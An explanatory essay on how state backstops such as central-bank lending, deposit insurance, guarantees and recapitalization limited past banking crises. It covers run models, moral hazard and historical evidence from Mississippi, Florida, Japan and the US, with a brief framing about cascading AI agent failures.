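# How far state backstops limited past systemic crises, and whether they would work for AI agent failures

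## What state backstops are and what they are credited with

A state backstop is a commitment to supply money, guarantees, power or goods when the normal source fails. Governments set up some backstops decades before they are needed and improvise others over a weekend. *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) lists 1,946 interventions in banking crises, the earliest from the year 33, when the Roman Senate paid cash to struggling debtors.

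It is hard to say how much damage such measures prevent, because what would have happened without them can only be estimated. US output fell by about 4% from peak to trough in the 2007–09 crisis. *The Financial Crisis* (2015), by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, simulated the same years without the bank rescues and fiscal stimulus and found a fall of close to 14%. If that estimate is roughly right, the crisis could have done far more damage than was recorded. The estimate could also be wrong, in which case the US government got much less than its officials believed for the some $12 trillion it committed in loans, guarantees, purchases and stimulus.

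The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software, money or machines with little human direction. If failures can spread from agent to agent, someone will have to decide whether a state could contain them, and past backstops are the main experience to draw on.

### Systemic crises and runs

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads until a whole system, such as banking or electricity, stops working. On a power grid, when one line fails, its current shifts onto neighbouring lines, which overload in turn. The boundary is less clear in banking, so researchers need a rule. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, require both significant distress in the banks (runs, losses or liquidations) and significant intervention by the state. Intervention is significant if the state used at least three of six measures, among them deposit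 freezes, nationalizations, guarantees and extensive lending. Distress alone is enough only when it is severe, for example when bad loans exceed 20% of all loans. By this rule they find 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

Most banking crises involve a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money only because they expect others to do the same. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they take deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lend the money out for years, and they cannot call in the loans quickly. Even a depositor who thinks her bank is sound therefore has reason to withdraw if she expects others to. On 9 March 2023, according to Laeven and Valencia, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Firms and other banks can also run by refusing to renew short-term loans, as they did on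 a large scale in 2008.

An illiquid bank has enough assets to cover its debts but cannot pay today, while an insolvent bank's assets are worth less than its debts. The two conditions need different remedies, but illiquidity can lead to insolvency. For example, a bank with loans worth 100 and deposits of 90 is solvent, but if a run forces it to sell the loans within a week and the best offer is 80, it becomes insolvent. Officials must often guess which condition they face, and Laeven and Valencia give that difficulty as one reason some governments keep lending to banks that need a different remedy.

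### What each backstop supplies

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually the central bank, that lends to firms in a panic when nobody else will. It lends cash, often the same day, against assets the borrower pledges. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist whose rule central bankers still cite, wanted it to lend freely, on good security, at a penalty rate. Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, notes that such lending can keep a strong firm from running out of cash but cannot make a nonviable firm viable. The borrower has to repay the loan, so it adds nothing to the capital that absorbs the firm's losses.

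Recapitalization does add to that cushion. The state puts new capital into a bank that is insolvent or close to it, usually in exchange for shares. This tends to happen late, because it spends public money openly and often needs a new law. In 2007 no American authority had the power to put capital into a bank. Congress granted that power in October 2008, seven months after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, and for most of that time the authorities had to rely mainly on the Federal Reserve's loans.

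Deposit insurance is a promise, made before any crisis, to repay deposits up to a limit if a bank fails. It pays depositors rather than banks, and a well-organised scheme pays within days. Ideally it seldom has to pay, because depositors who are sure of their money have no reason to run. Its weakness is that it leaves deposits above the limit uncovered. These made up about 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in the same month.

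A blanket guarantee is a promise, usually made in a crisis, to repay all or nearly all bank creditors. A government can announce one in an evening without spending anything that day, which makes it the fastest financial backstop. It is only as good as the state's fiscal capacity, meaning what the state can raise or borrow to honour its promises. Metrick and Schmelzing find that guarantees of bank debts are more common in richer countries and in those that can carry more debt, as one would expect if creditors consider whether the state can keep its promise.

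The physical backstops include load shedding and black start, both used on power grids. Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting a few customers so that most keep their power. When a large power station drops out, automatic switches or human operators cut off some districts within seconds or minutes so that demand again matches supply. Black start means restarting a grid after it has collapsed. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so engineers begin with the few that do not, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to bring back the others in stages over hours or days.

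A strategic reserve is a stock of goods, such as oil, that a state keeps, or orders companies to keep, for emergencies. Oil goes to refiners and medicines go to hospitals. The goods already exist, but moving them takes days or weeks.

### Stopping the spread, shortening the recovery, compensating victims

People who say that a backstop "worked" can mean that it stopped a failure from spreading, shortened the recovery, or compensated the victims, and these meanings are easy to confuse. Load shedding stops a failure from spreading but does not help the customers it disconnects. Black start begins after the spread is over, so it only shortens the recovery.

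Claims that compensation avoided damage deserve particular suspicion, because repaying a depositor moves her loss to the insurance fund or the taxpayer. The total loss shrinks only if the payment prevents further harm, such as a missed payroll or a run on the next bank. Deposit insurance can both shift losses and prevent further ones. The American response of March 2023 apparently did both, when the authorities protected every depositor at the first two failed banks and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility on generous terms for other banks. Laeven and Valencia conclude that early intervention kept the runs from becoming systemic, which is a reasonable reading, though they do not test it against other explanations.

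A backstop can also slow a panic without ending it. According to Geithner, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at the time, the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 slowed the run on American finance but did not stop it. Blinder and Zandi say the panic ended only in the spring of 2009. That spring, regulators made the largest banks work out how much capital they would need to survive losses like those of the 1930s, and told them to raise it from investors or take it from the state on harsh terms.

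A policy that limits the depth of a banking crisis may also prolong it. Banking crises last longer in high-income countries, and one explanation from Laeven and Valencia is that governments able to limit the damage with loose monetary policy and public spending feel less urgency about cleaning up their banks.

### Three positions

Many economists, and most officials who fought the 2008 crisis, believe that state intervention is what limited the harm. In their account, failing banks stop lending, so sound businesses lose their credit and lay people off. The newly unemployed then default on their mortgages, which weakens the banks further. They argue that only the state can break this loop, because private lenders are each safer holding cash, while people still believe the state's promises.

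Supporters point to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that the US government let fail on 15 September 2008. Lending between banks stopped, and within days the government was rescuing much of the rest of the industry. Output then fell at an annual rate of 8.2% in the last quarter of the year. The episode suggests that backstops limit crises, but the evidence is ambiguous because Blinder and Zandi themselves blame the government's inconsistency. It had protected Bear Stearns's creditors in March and wiped out Lehman's in September, so nobody knew whom it would protect next. On that reading, the earlier rescue and the expectations it created helped to cause the panic.

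The opposing view is that the system would have stabilised anyway, or that private parties would have acted. Baker (2013), in *The Financial Crisis and the Second Great Depression Myth*, denies that the bailouts saved the country from a second Great Depression. But writing for the think tank CEPR (2012), he granted that the big Wall Street banks would have failed without trillions of dollars in public loans and guarantees. He was answering two economists who had cited a survey in which no economist would dispute that the bailouts lowered unemployment. The dispute is therefore over whether the banks' failure would have meant a decade of misery or a couple of bad years followed by a clean-up.

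Argentina is the usual example of the milder outcome. Its banking system collapsed in 2001–02, but the economy had stabilised by the second quarter of 2002 and had recovered its losses by the end of 2003, according to Fortune's *Did Geithner save America from a second Great Depression?* (2014). The article credits the recovery to aggressive action by Argentina's government and central bank. The case therefore supports the claim that a state can let its banks collapse and repair the economy afterwards, but not that it can stay out altogether.

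The case for private action rests on older history. Until the Great Depression, shareholders in most American and Canadian banks had to put in more money if their bank failed, which gave depositors another source of repayment. Acharya, Rajan and Shu (2025), in *When is Less More?*, argue that cheap central-bank support may have displaced such arrangements. If so, private rescuers are absent today partly because of the backstop, and their absence does not prove that none could exist. The argument is mainly theoretical, however, and even in the paper's model private insurance does not eliminate panicked selling.

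A third view is that the interventions moved the damage rather than removing it. Some of it went to taxpayers. Laeven and Valencia put the median direct cost of a crisis to governments at 6.7% of GDP in high-income countries and 7.5% elsewhere, before any money is recovered. For the United States, this criticism is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue fund Congress created in 2008, ended up costing about $40 billion, and the part that went to the financial system made a small profit. But a later profit does not show that the risk was small, because a guarantee that is never called on adds no cost to these figures, however risky it was at the time.

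The stronger case against backstops is that they make the next crisis more likely by creating moral hazard, the extra risk that people take because someone else will bear the loss. Basis Point Insight's *How the Fed Became a Lender of Immediate Resort* argues that new facilities in 2023 in effect extended the safety net to some $9 trillion of uninsured deposits, which may have steadied markets while leaving bankers' incentives unchanged. Ferguson, Kornejew and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Net*, studied central banks in 17 advanced economies and found that supporting markets made a crisis milder, but that central banks which did so were more likely to see another boom and bust later. On present evidence, it looks more plausible that backstops both reduce harm in the current crisis and add to it later than that they do only one or the other. How the harm avoided compares with the harm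 added remains an open question.

### Counterfactuals and the selection problem

Crediting a backstop with limiting a crisis requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The Heritage Foundation's *Bank Bailouts, Stimulus Didn't Ward Off Depression* objects that such claims are impossible to refute. No one can check them directly, because no one can observe a United States that let its banks fail. But the article's own claim that the bailouts made no difference also depends on an estimate of this kind. Some of these estimates are still better founded than others.

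Comparing crises in which the state stepped in with crises in which it did not can make intervention look harmful, because the worst crises attract the largest interventions. Earlier researchers who made this comparison found that countries lost more output when their central banks lent freely. Ferguson and colleagues reply that central banks lend freely only in severe crises, so the comparison is mostly between severe crises and mild ones.

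To get round this problem, they looked at who was running the central bank. They used speeches, newspapers and biographies to classify each governor by views held before the crisis, either as a "hawk" who worried about moral hazard and prices or as a "dove" who cared more about growth and jobs. Doves were 36% more likely to expand the central bank's balance sheet in a crisis. A governor's earlier views should have little to do with how bad the next crisis is, so whether a hawk or a dove is in office when it hits is somewhat random. On this basis they estimate that a balance-sheet expansion of at least 15% raised real output by 21% in total over the following three years, compared with no support. That is a very large effect, and I would not rely on the exact figure. The method also assumes that doves and hawks did not differ in any other way that affected the economy. They controlled for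 government spending, but that removes only part of the doubt.

Selection also works in the other direction, because a rescue that succeeds early enough can keep an episode off the list of crises. Laeven and Valencia's list omits the failures of March 2023 and Credit Suisse, although the Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, around a fifth of Swiss GDP. Metrick and Schmelzing looked for such cases and found 455 episodes that had interventions but were missing from four standard lists, in addition to the 456 crises on those lists. Output losses over five years averaged 17.6% of a year's GDP in the listed crises and 9.2% in the unlisted episodes. The interventions may have halved the damage, or the unlisted episodes may have been milder to begin with.

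Other kinds of evidence avoid some of these problems but have their own. A simulation can remove a policy, but its result depends on the relationships the modellers built in. Comparing banks that got help with similar banks that did not holds the crisis constant, but it understates the effect if the help also benefited the unaided banks by calming the whole system. An event study measures how prices moved when a government announced a policy, so it captures what investors believed that day, which may have been wrong. Engineers can test whether a power station restarts without outside electricity, but not how a real blackout would have gone if the station had lacked that ability. Because these methods have different errors, agreement between two of them is stronger evidence than a more precise result from either.

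## Models of why backstops stop panics, and when they cannot

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) describes a bank that has perfectly safe loans but can fail just because its depositors expect it to. Most later theory about backstops starts from this model.

### One sound bank, two outcomes

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with 100 depositors who each put in $1. The example here keeps those depositors but assumes that loans sold early fetch only 80 cents on the dollar. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank keeps $25 in cash for them and lends out $75, and the loans double in value by maturity. Each depositor can withdraw $1 on demand or wait and receive an equal share of whatever is left at the end.

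Depositors do better with the bank than on their own. Someone who made the loans herself would get only 80 cents if she needed the money early, and someone who held cash would never have more than $1. The bank can offer $1 early or $2 late because it knows roughly how many depositors will need cash early, even though no depositor knows whether she will be one of them.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays them from its cash, the loans grow to $150, and the other 75 get $2 each. A depositor who expects this should wait. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank has to sell its loans for $60, which with its $25 in cash makes $85. The first 85 people in the queue get their dollar, and everyone else gets nothing, including anyone who waited. A depositor who expects this should therefore run too. Either expectation fulfils itself, even though the loans are equally good in both cases. Waiting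 becomes worse than withdrawing once more than 75 people withdraw. With 80 withdrawals, for example, the bank would have sold so many loans that each of the 20 who waited would get about 63 cents.

Almost anything that all depositors can see, such as a run at another bank, may push them past that point. Diamond notes that a false newspaper story can do it even if many readers know it is false, because they expect others to act on it.

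Now suppose the government promises that every depositor will get at least her dollar whenever she asks for it. A depositor who runs gets $1. If she waits, she gets $2 if the others don't run and $1 at worst. Unless she needs the money now, she has nothing to gain by running, whatever she thinks the others will do. So only the 25 who need their money withdraw, the bank pays them itself, and the government spends nothing. If everyone ran, the government would have to cover $15, the gap between the $100 of deposits and the $85 the bank could raise, but this does not happen if depositors believe the promise.

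A bank can get the same result without the state by announcing that it will stop paying after the 25th withdrawal. This works only if the bank knows how many people really need their money. If the number is 35, it locks out ten people with real needs. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no uninsured bank contract handles this uncertainty perfectly, and that tax-financed deposit insurance can, because a government can tax people after they have withdrawn, while a bank cannot take its money back. When the number of withdrawals varies, though, the government may actually have to levy the tax, and a badly designed tax could do more harm than the insurance does good.

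### Lending, and why it cannot cure insolvency

A central bank could also end this run by following Bagehot's rule of 1873, which is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a high interest rate. Henry Thornton, a banker and member of parliament, had worked out most of the rule in 1802. Depositors run because they fear there won't be enough cash, and a central bank that rations its loans confirms that fear. Requiring good collateral, valued as it would be in normal times, protects the central bank's own money and keeps out banks whose assets are bad. The high rate encourages banks to borrow elsewhere if they can, and to repay once the panic is over.

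In the example, the central bank would lend $75 against the bank's loans. The bank could then pay every depositor without selling anything at 80 cents. When the loans matured it would have $150, enough to repay the central bank even at 10% interest and keep $67.50.

But suppose the loans are bad and will bring in only $45. Including its cash, the bank has $70 against debts of $100. If the central bank lends it $75, all the depositors can withdraw their money, but the bank then owes $75 and has only $45, so the $30 shortfall has passed from the depositors to the central bank. If the central bank follows Bagehot's rule and lends only the $45 that the collateral is worth, the first 70 depositors get their money and the last 30 lose everything. Recapitalization covers the shortfall because the bank never has to repay the $30 of new capital. However, the state's shares may be worth much less than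 it paid, and it would have to put in more than $30 to leave any cushion against further losses.

Diamond and Dybvig find that a promise to lend to banks and a promise to insure deposits are nearly identical when bank loans carry no risk. When loans are risky, a central bank has to judge which banks are sound, and depositors may run because they doubt it will choose to help. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve had the power to lend to failing banks but used it little.

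### Why panic and insolvency are hard to tell apart

Rochet and Vives (2002) defend Bagehot's rule in *Coordination failures and the lender of last resort*. Some economists think the rule is obsolete because a solvent bank can always borrow from other banks if the interbank market works well. In Rochet and Vives's model, however, a solvent bank can fail to find a lender because each investor worries about what the others will do. The model also determines whether a given bank suffers a run, which the original theory left open.

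Goldstein and Pauzner do this for ordinary depositors in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. They use a global game, a model in which each person has a slightly different private estimate of the bank's prospects. If the prospects are terrible, everyone withdraws whatever the others do. A depositor whose estimate is just above that level knows that many others have estimates below it and will withdraw, so she does too. The same reasoning leads slightly more optimistic depositors to withdraw, and so on, until the reward for waiting is large enough to justify the risk. There is a run whenever the bank's prospects are below that threshold, and not otherwise.

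The threshold can be high. Suppose the loans in the example will either double or become worthless, and fetch 80 cents if sold early. A depositor exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether most people are gloomier than she is, so she considers any number of withdrawals between 25 and 100 equally likely. Withdrawing then brings her 98 cents on average. Waiting brings $1.20 on average if the loans pay off and nothing if they do not. If she cares only about the average, withdrawing and waiting are equally good when the loans have about an 82% chance of paying off. If she could count on the others to wait, she would wait at any chance over 50%. Between 50% and 82%, depositors therefore run on a bank they would have left alone if they had trusted one another to wait.

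This makes the historical record hard to interpret. If a bank with a 70% chance collapses in a run, investigators will find doubtful loans on its books and may conclude that depositors were right to leave, even though the run was a panic. Evidence that runs tend to follow bad news therefore does not show that a backstop would have been useless.

It does mean the backstop is no longer free. A guarantee would stop the run on the 70% bank, but the government would have a 30% chance of having to pay $75 to the depositors who stayed, an average cost of $22.50. That may well be worth paying, because a run turns the bank's assets into $85, whereas without one they are worth $130 on average.

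### Promises too large to believe

Depositors have good reason to believe a guarantee only if

G − A ≤ F

where G is the total promised, A is the least that the banks' own assets might bring in, and F is the guarantor's fiscal capacity. For the bank with safe loans, G is $100 and A is $85, so the government must be able to find $15. If it can find only $10, a full run would leave some depositors with nothing, and it again makes sense to run if everyone else does. The weaker promise is still of some use, because the tipping point moves from 75 withdrawals to 81. It takes a bigger scare to start the run, but the bad outcome remains possible.

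The condition is harder to meet when the loans might not be repaid. If they could become worthless, A falls to the $25 of cash, and the government must be able to provide $75.

The size of the banking system matters just as much. If a country has a yearly GDP of $100 billion and bank deposits of the same amount, and its banks could raise 85% of that in a panic, the gap is 15% of GDP, which a state with good credit can probably borrow. If deposits are instead $800 billion, the same 15% shortfall is $120 billion, more than the country produces in a year. A promise to cover that gap will not reassure depositors who do the calculation, and Iceland and Lebanon both made promises they could not keep. The amount the state can raise can also shrink during a crisis, because investors who doubt the banks begin to doubt the government behind them.

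A state that issues its own currency can always create the money to repay depositors. Diamond and Dybvig treat this as another tax, since depositors get every dollar they are owed but each dollar buys less. Creating money does not help when deposits are in a foreign currency. Private insurers cannot tax or create money, so they have to hold reserves against the whole shortfall. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expect private insurance to remain a small part of the market.

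### Moral hazard

A guarantee that works also gives depositors no reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank has $100 of insured deposits and no capital of its own, and can make either loans that return $105 for certain or loans that return $130 or $70 with equal probability. The risky loans are worse, since they return only $100 on average. But the owners keep $5 from the safe loans and an average of $15 from the risky ones, because the insurer covers the $30 shortfall if the risky loans return $70. Uninsured depositors would have demanded higher interest or taken their money elsewhere.

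Wallace and Kareken (1977), in *Deposit Insurance and Bank Regulation*, made the strongest version of this argument. In their model, uninsured, unregulated banks hold safe assets, so insurance creates the incentive to take risks and brings no benefit. Diamond and Dybvig reply that this result assumes a complete set of financial markets, in which people can already insure against needing their money early. If they cannot, deposit insurance has a benefit to weigh against the risk-taking it encourages.

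A more worrying form of moral hazard can arise even without deposit insurance. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models a central bank that can help troubled banks by cutting interest rates. A cut affects the whole economy, and much of the harm it does is the same however many banks need help. The central bank will therefore not cut rates for one reckless bank, but it has little choice if most banks are in trouble. This makes each bank safer taking the risks that the others take, while a cautious bank earns less without being any better protected. In the model, banks even choose investments that will go bad at the same time as everyone else's. Breaking up large banks would not help, because many small banks making the same bet would force the same rescue.

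Farhi and Tirole point out that American commercial banks relied less on retail deposits in 2007 than in 2002, and that some large banks had promised support to off-balance-sheet vehicles that borrowed for less than a month at a time. These facts fit the theory but do not show that banks were counting on a rescue. Farhi and Tirole also say the banks were exploiting loopholes in the capital rules, which would have been profitable even if they expected no rescue.

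The usual reply is that regulation can offset the incentive. If the owners of the gambling bank must supply $30 of its $100, they end up with $35 from the safe loans and an average of $30 from the risky ones, so they choose the safe ones. Farhi and Tirole recommend requiring banks to hold liquid assets or capping their short-term debt, especially at the institutions a government would be most tempted to rescue. Such rules may also make runs rarer. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* builds on Goldstein and Pauzner's model, and in it the point at which depositors run depends partly on the bank's balance sheet, which regulators can influence.

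Resolution rules for closing failed banks are meant to protect depositors while shareholders lose their investment and managers lose their jobs. They are less effective against the collective problem, because a government that has promised to be harsh may relent when half the banks are failing at once, and bankers know this. Capital and liquidity rules don't depend on the government's resolve in a crisis, but they do depend on regulators seeing the risks that banks take. Regulation can in principle contain the moral hazard that a guarantee creates, but a government that offers the guarantee and neglects supervision gets the full moral hazard.

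### What the models leave open

In theory, a promise can stop a run if depositors believe it, whoever makes it can pay, and someone restrains the banks afterwards. The theory does not measure how much damage a real backstop prevents. In the example, the government needs $15 because loans sold early fetch 80 cents on the dollar. It would need $3.75 if they fetched 95 cents and $37.50 if they fetched 50 cents, and nobody knows beforehand what loans will fetch in a panic.

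Even the claim that banks are naturally prone to runs depends on the assumptions. Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, worked out the best deposit contract in Goldstein and Pauzner's setting and found that it might not expose the bank to runs. Diamond and Dybvig concluded from their model that runs directly caused much of the economic damage of the Great Depression. A statistical study by Ben Bernanke supported this conclusion, but the model, which has a single bank and no currency, could not have established it alone.

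The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the model rests on myths about American bank runs. It also thinks the article contributed to the spread of explicit deposit insurance, from 20 countries to 87 in the two decades after publication. Those governments could have learned from the model why insurance might work, but not how much harm it would prevent.

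## Banks that got help compared with similar banks that did not

Researchers could measure a backstop properly only by helping a random half of the banks in a panic and leaving the rest alone. Conditions in Mississippi came close to this in December 1930, because the boundary between two Federal Reserve districts ran across the middle of the state and the two Reserve Banks disagreed about whether to lend.

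### Mississippi, 1930

The Reserve Bank in Atlanta served the southern half of Mississippi, and the one in St. Louis served the northern half. Atlanta followed Bagehot's rule and had rushed cash to banks in four earlier panics. The St. Louis directors believed that credit should shrink in a recession because a smaller economy needs less of it, and a bank that wanted $1 of cash from them had to hand over $2 of its most liquid assets. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares banks in the two halves. Mississippi was a small part of each district, so neither Reserve Bank had chosen its policy because of conditions there, which removes much of the selection problem.

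A large financial group in Tennessee collapsed in November 1930. Over the next three weeks, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta increased its lending to member banks by $2.8 million, while lending by the St. Louis Fed fell by $2.1 million. The panic reached Mississippi on 19 December and spread across the state within a week. Few Mississippi banks belonged to the Federal Reserve, so help mostly reached them through correspondents, which were larger city banks that could borrow from the Fed and lend them the money.

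The table gives the percentage of banks that suspended, meaning they closed for at least one business day, and the percentage that closed permanently.

| Year from July | Suspended, south (Atlanta) | Suspended, north (St. Louis) | Closed for good, south | Closed for good, north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930–31 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| 1931–32 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
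| 1932–33 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

In the year before the panic, southern banks were more likely to fail than northern ones. In July 1931 the St. Louis Reserve Bank eased its collateral demands and began to lend more, and after that the two halves had similar failure rates. Whatever protected southern banks therefore did so only while the two Reserve Banks' policies differed. Reserve Bank lending could do little about bad loans, which Richardson and Troost consider the main cause of the later failures. About one bank in eight still suspended operations in 1931–32, when both Reserve Banks were lending.

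The two groups of banks were similar beforehand. In 1929 both held about 38% of their assets in cash, and the same state examiners inspected them in rotation. Southern banks were larger on average, but the difference in outcomes remains after adjusting for size. It also remains among banks within 50 miles of the district border, and among banks founded before the Federal Reserve existed, whose owners could not have chosen a district for its lending policy. Richardson and Troost read seven newspapers covering the months around the panic and found no other event that could explain the difference. Any such event would have to have begun in December, ended by early March, and affected banks on only one side of the border.

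Many of the northern banks that closed were probably sound. Examiners had rated the assets as good at 37 of the 67 northern banks that suspended during the panic, compared with 3 of 12 in the south. Court-appointed receivers had to sell the assets of the northern banks that never reopened, and by the end of 1933 they had raised only 80% of what examiners had expected from the assets left after the first sales. In the south, where receivers had much less to sell, they raised 99%. The Diamond and Dybvig model assumes that forced sales cause losses like those in the north.

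Richardson and Troost conclude that if St. Louis had copied Atlanta's policy, fewer northern banks would have failed, lending would have held up better and the contraction would have been milder. They do not give a number for the north alone, but the southern rates in their data suggest that about 24 of the 167 northern banks would have suspended in 1930–31 instead of 66, and 12 would have closed for good instead of 31. Their statistical model of the whole state gives similar results. Depending on the controls, the panic raised a bank's cumulative risk of failing by 36 to 43 percentage points, and Atlanta's policy lowered it by 28 to 37 points.

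The benefit to the wider economy is less clear. Lending fell less in the south, and the number of wholesale firms there fell by 18% between 1929 and 1933, compared with 35% in the north. But wholesale sales fell by 58% in the south and 66% in the north, so southern businesses still suffered a depression. Counties lost about $4 of yearly wholesale trade for each dollar of loans at banks that the panic closed for good. This figure is plausible because merchants typically borrowed for three months, so they used the same dollar four times a year. Bank closures at other times had no clear effect on trade. This suggests that bank failures do most damage when they happen together, though the evidence is a correlation across 82 counties, not a second experiment.

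Atlanta's help was also cheap. Banks repaid the loans, and the Reserve Bank made a profit on them.

The Mississippi comparison shows that lending saved local banks, but it understates the policy's full effect if lending in the south also helped banks in the north. Suppose a panic would close 40% of banks everywhere, and lending in the south cuts this to 15% there and, by calming people, to 30% in the north. The comparison would then show a benefit of 15 percentage points, although the lending reduced closures by 25 points in the south and 10 in the north. There is slight evidence of this in Mississippi, where northern banks near the border lost fewer deposits than those farther away. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if northern depositors had instead moved their money south, but Richardson and Troost looked for such a movement and did not find it.

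Evidence from one state also cannot show what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had lent this way nationally, which it failed to do. Richardson and Troost think national lending could have stemmed the first wave of panics at little cost, but they leave open whether stemming that wave would have prevented the later ones.

### Florida, 1929

The Atlanta Reserve Bank had faced a panic in Florida the year before. Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson (2010), in *Arresting Banking Panics*, trace it to April 1929, when an inspector found larvae of the Mediterranean fruit fly in some grapefruit. Officials quarantined the citrus groves and destroyed infested crops, and fruit production in the affected areas fell by 60%. Growers had bank loans due that autumn and little to sell. Congress considered compensating them but recessed at the end of June without doing so, and depositors began withdrawing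 their money.

Small country banks kept their reserves with correspondent banks in Tampa and drew on them to pay depositors. These withdrawals forced Citizens Bank and Trust, the correspondent of 20 other banks, to close on 17 July. Eighteen banks shut within 48 hours, and Time reported 25 failures in two weeks. The two large correspondents still open in Tampa lost 11% and 12% of their deposits in a single day. At that rate, both would have used up their ready reserves on the second day.

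The Atlanta Fed flew $1 million to Tampa that day and delivered another $5 million the next morning. Tellers stacked the notes where customers could see them, and a Reserve Bank official promised enough cash to pay every depositor at both banks if necessary. By closing time on the second day, the banks had taken in more than they had paid out. Atlanta shipped over $25 million to Florida by the second week of August.

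Florida had no comparable group of banks that went without help, so the number of failures avoided is an estimate. Carlson and colleagues measured how much more likely a bank was to fail if its correspondent failed, after allowing for the bank's earlier health, local runs and the quarantine. Between 20 July and 5 August, 8 of the 205 banks in the analysis failed. They estimate that 14 would have failed if the two Tampa correspondents had failed, and 61 if every large correspondent in the state had.

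These figures are much less certain than those for Mississippi. Citizens was the only large correspondent that failed, so the estimated effect of such a failure on other banks is based on a single case. The figures also assume that both Tampa banks would have closed without the cash. On the other hand, they leave out any panic at banks with no connection to those two. Carlson and colleagues therefore add a stress test in which every bank loses 30% of its deposits, roughly what the Citizens group lost. In this test, 139 banks would have run out of cash, but only 16 of them would have used up their securities too. How many would have failed depends on how easily the other 123 could have sold their securities.

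Better news about the fruit fly may also have helped to calm depositors. After 15 July inspectors found no trace of it in the worst-infested county, which made loans to growers look safer. But the run in Tampa began to ease within a day of the cash arriving, too quickly for the fruit fly news to be the main reason. Florida's 68 building and loan societies are further evidence that withdrawals, and not just bad loans, were closing banks. Most of their investments were in local property, but their customers had to give 30 days' notice to withdraw, and none of the societies failed.

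### Japan in the 1990s: how much capital is enough

Loans were enough in Tampa because the two banks facing runs were basically sound. A bank with large losses needs capital, and its effect is harder to measure because governments choose which banks receive it and how much they get.

Giannetti and Simonov (2013), in *On the Real Effects of Bank Bailouts*, studied firms that borrowed from recapitalized banks during the Japanese banking crisis of the 1990s. They found that capital injections large enough to bring a bank up to its capital requirement increased lending and encouraged firms to invest. Smaller injections did not increase lending. They encouraged banks to keep refinancing bad loans and supported investment by unviable "zombie" firms.

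A small capital injection can leave a weak bank's lending unchanged. Suppose a bank must hold 8 in capital and reports 8, but has 6 of bad loans it has not written off. If it admits the losses, its capital falls to 2 and the regulator steps in. To avoid that, it lends its bad borrowers enough to keep up their interest payments. If the state adds 2, the bank would still have only 4 after admitting the losses, so it keeps lending to the same borrowers. If the state adds 6, the bank can write off the loans, meet the requirement and lend to sounder borrowers.

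Averaging over all rescued banks hides this difference. In an earlier draft, Giannetti and Simonov reported that after recapitalization, banks made larger loans to both weak and strong firms, and that their clients created no more jobs than comparable firms did. Those averages alone could suggest that the rescue achieved little. But the finding about size has its own weakness. The banks that received enough money may have been in less trouble to begin with, since a small capital shortfall takes less money to fill.

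### The US Capital Purchase Program

The Capital Purchase Program, the part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program that put public money into banks, invested $204.9 billion in 709 banking organisations from October 2008. By the end of 2012 the Treasury had received more than $220 billion back. The first $125 billion went to nine large firms that had not applied for it. The others applied, and officials preferred healthier ones, according to *Did Saving Wall Street Really Save Main Street?* (Berger and Roman, 2015). A simple comparison of recipients with other banks would therefore tend to make the program look more effective than it was.

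Veronesi and Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's gift*, estimated that the October announcement raised the value of the largest banks' shares and debts by $130 billion at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion, a net gain of $86–109 billion. They attribute the gain to a lower chance of bankruptcy, which they estimate would have destroyed 22% of a bank's total value. The bondholders of three former investment banks gained the most.

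Estimates from market prices, like these, work best when an announcement is unexpected. According to Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*, this one surprised the banks' chief executives. But the plan combined capital with guarantees, so the $130 billion is not the value of the capital alone. In a December 2008 draft, Veronesi and Zingales had put the gain at $109 billion and the cost at $112–135 billion, which meant that the plan created no value in the banking sector. Their estimate of the net gain rose from nothing to about $100 billion within a year, so the result clearly depends heavily on method. The final figure also counts only what investors in the banks gained, and leaves out any benefit to other firms or to workers.

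Berger and Roman looked for those wider benefits by testing whether economic conditions improved more after 2008 in states where a larger share of banks had received capital, allowing for differences between states and for national trends. They estimate that the program gave the average state 8.09 additional jobs per 1,000 people and reduced bankruptcies per 1,000 people by 1.08 for individuals and 0.052 for businesses. Most of the jobs came in 2009 and 2010, and the effect on hiring then faded. The program seems to have worked mainly by increasing lending on commercial property and guarantees for property projects.

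This comparison misses any benefit that reached all states equally, so Berger and Roman say they may have understated the effect. The estimate could also be too high, because they had found in other work that rescued banks took market share from unaided ones, and some of the new business in one state may have been lost in another. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the capital helped the places that received it, but adding it up nationally would not give the number of jobs the program saved.

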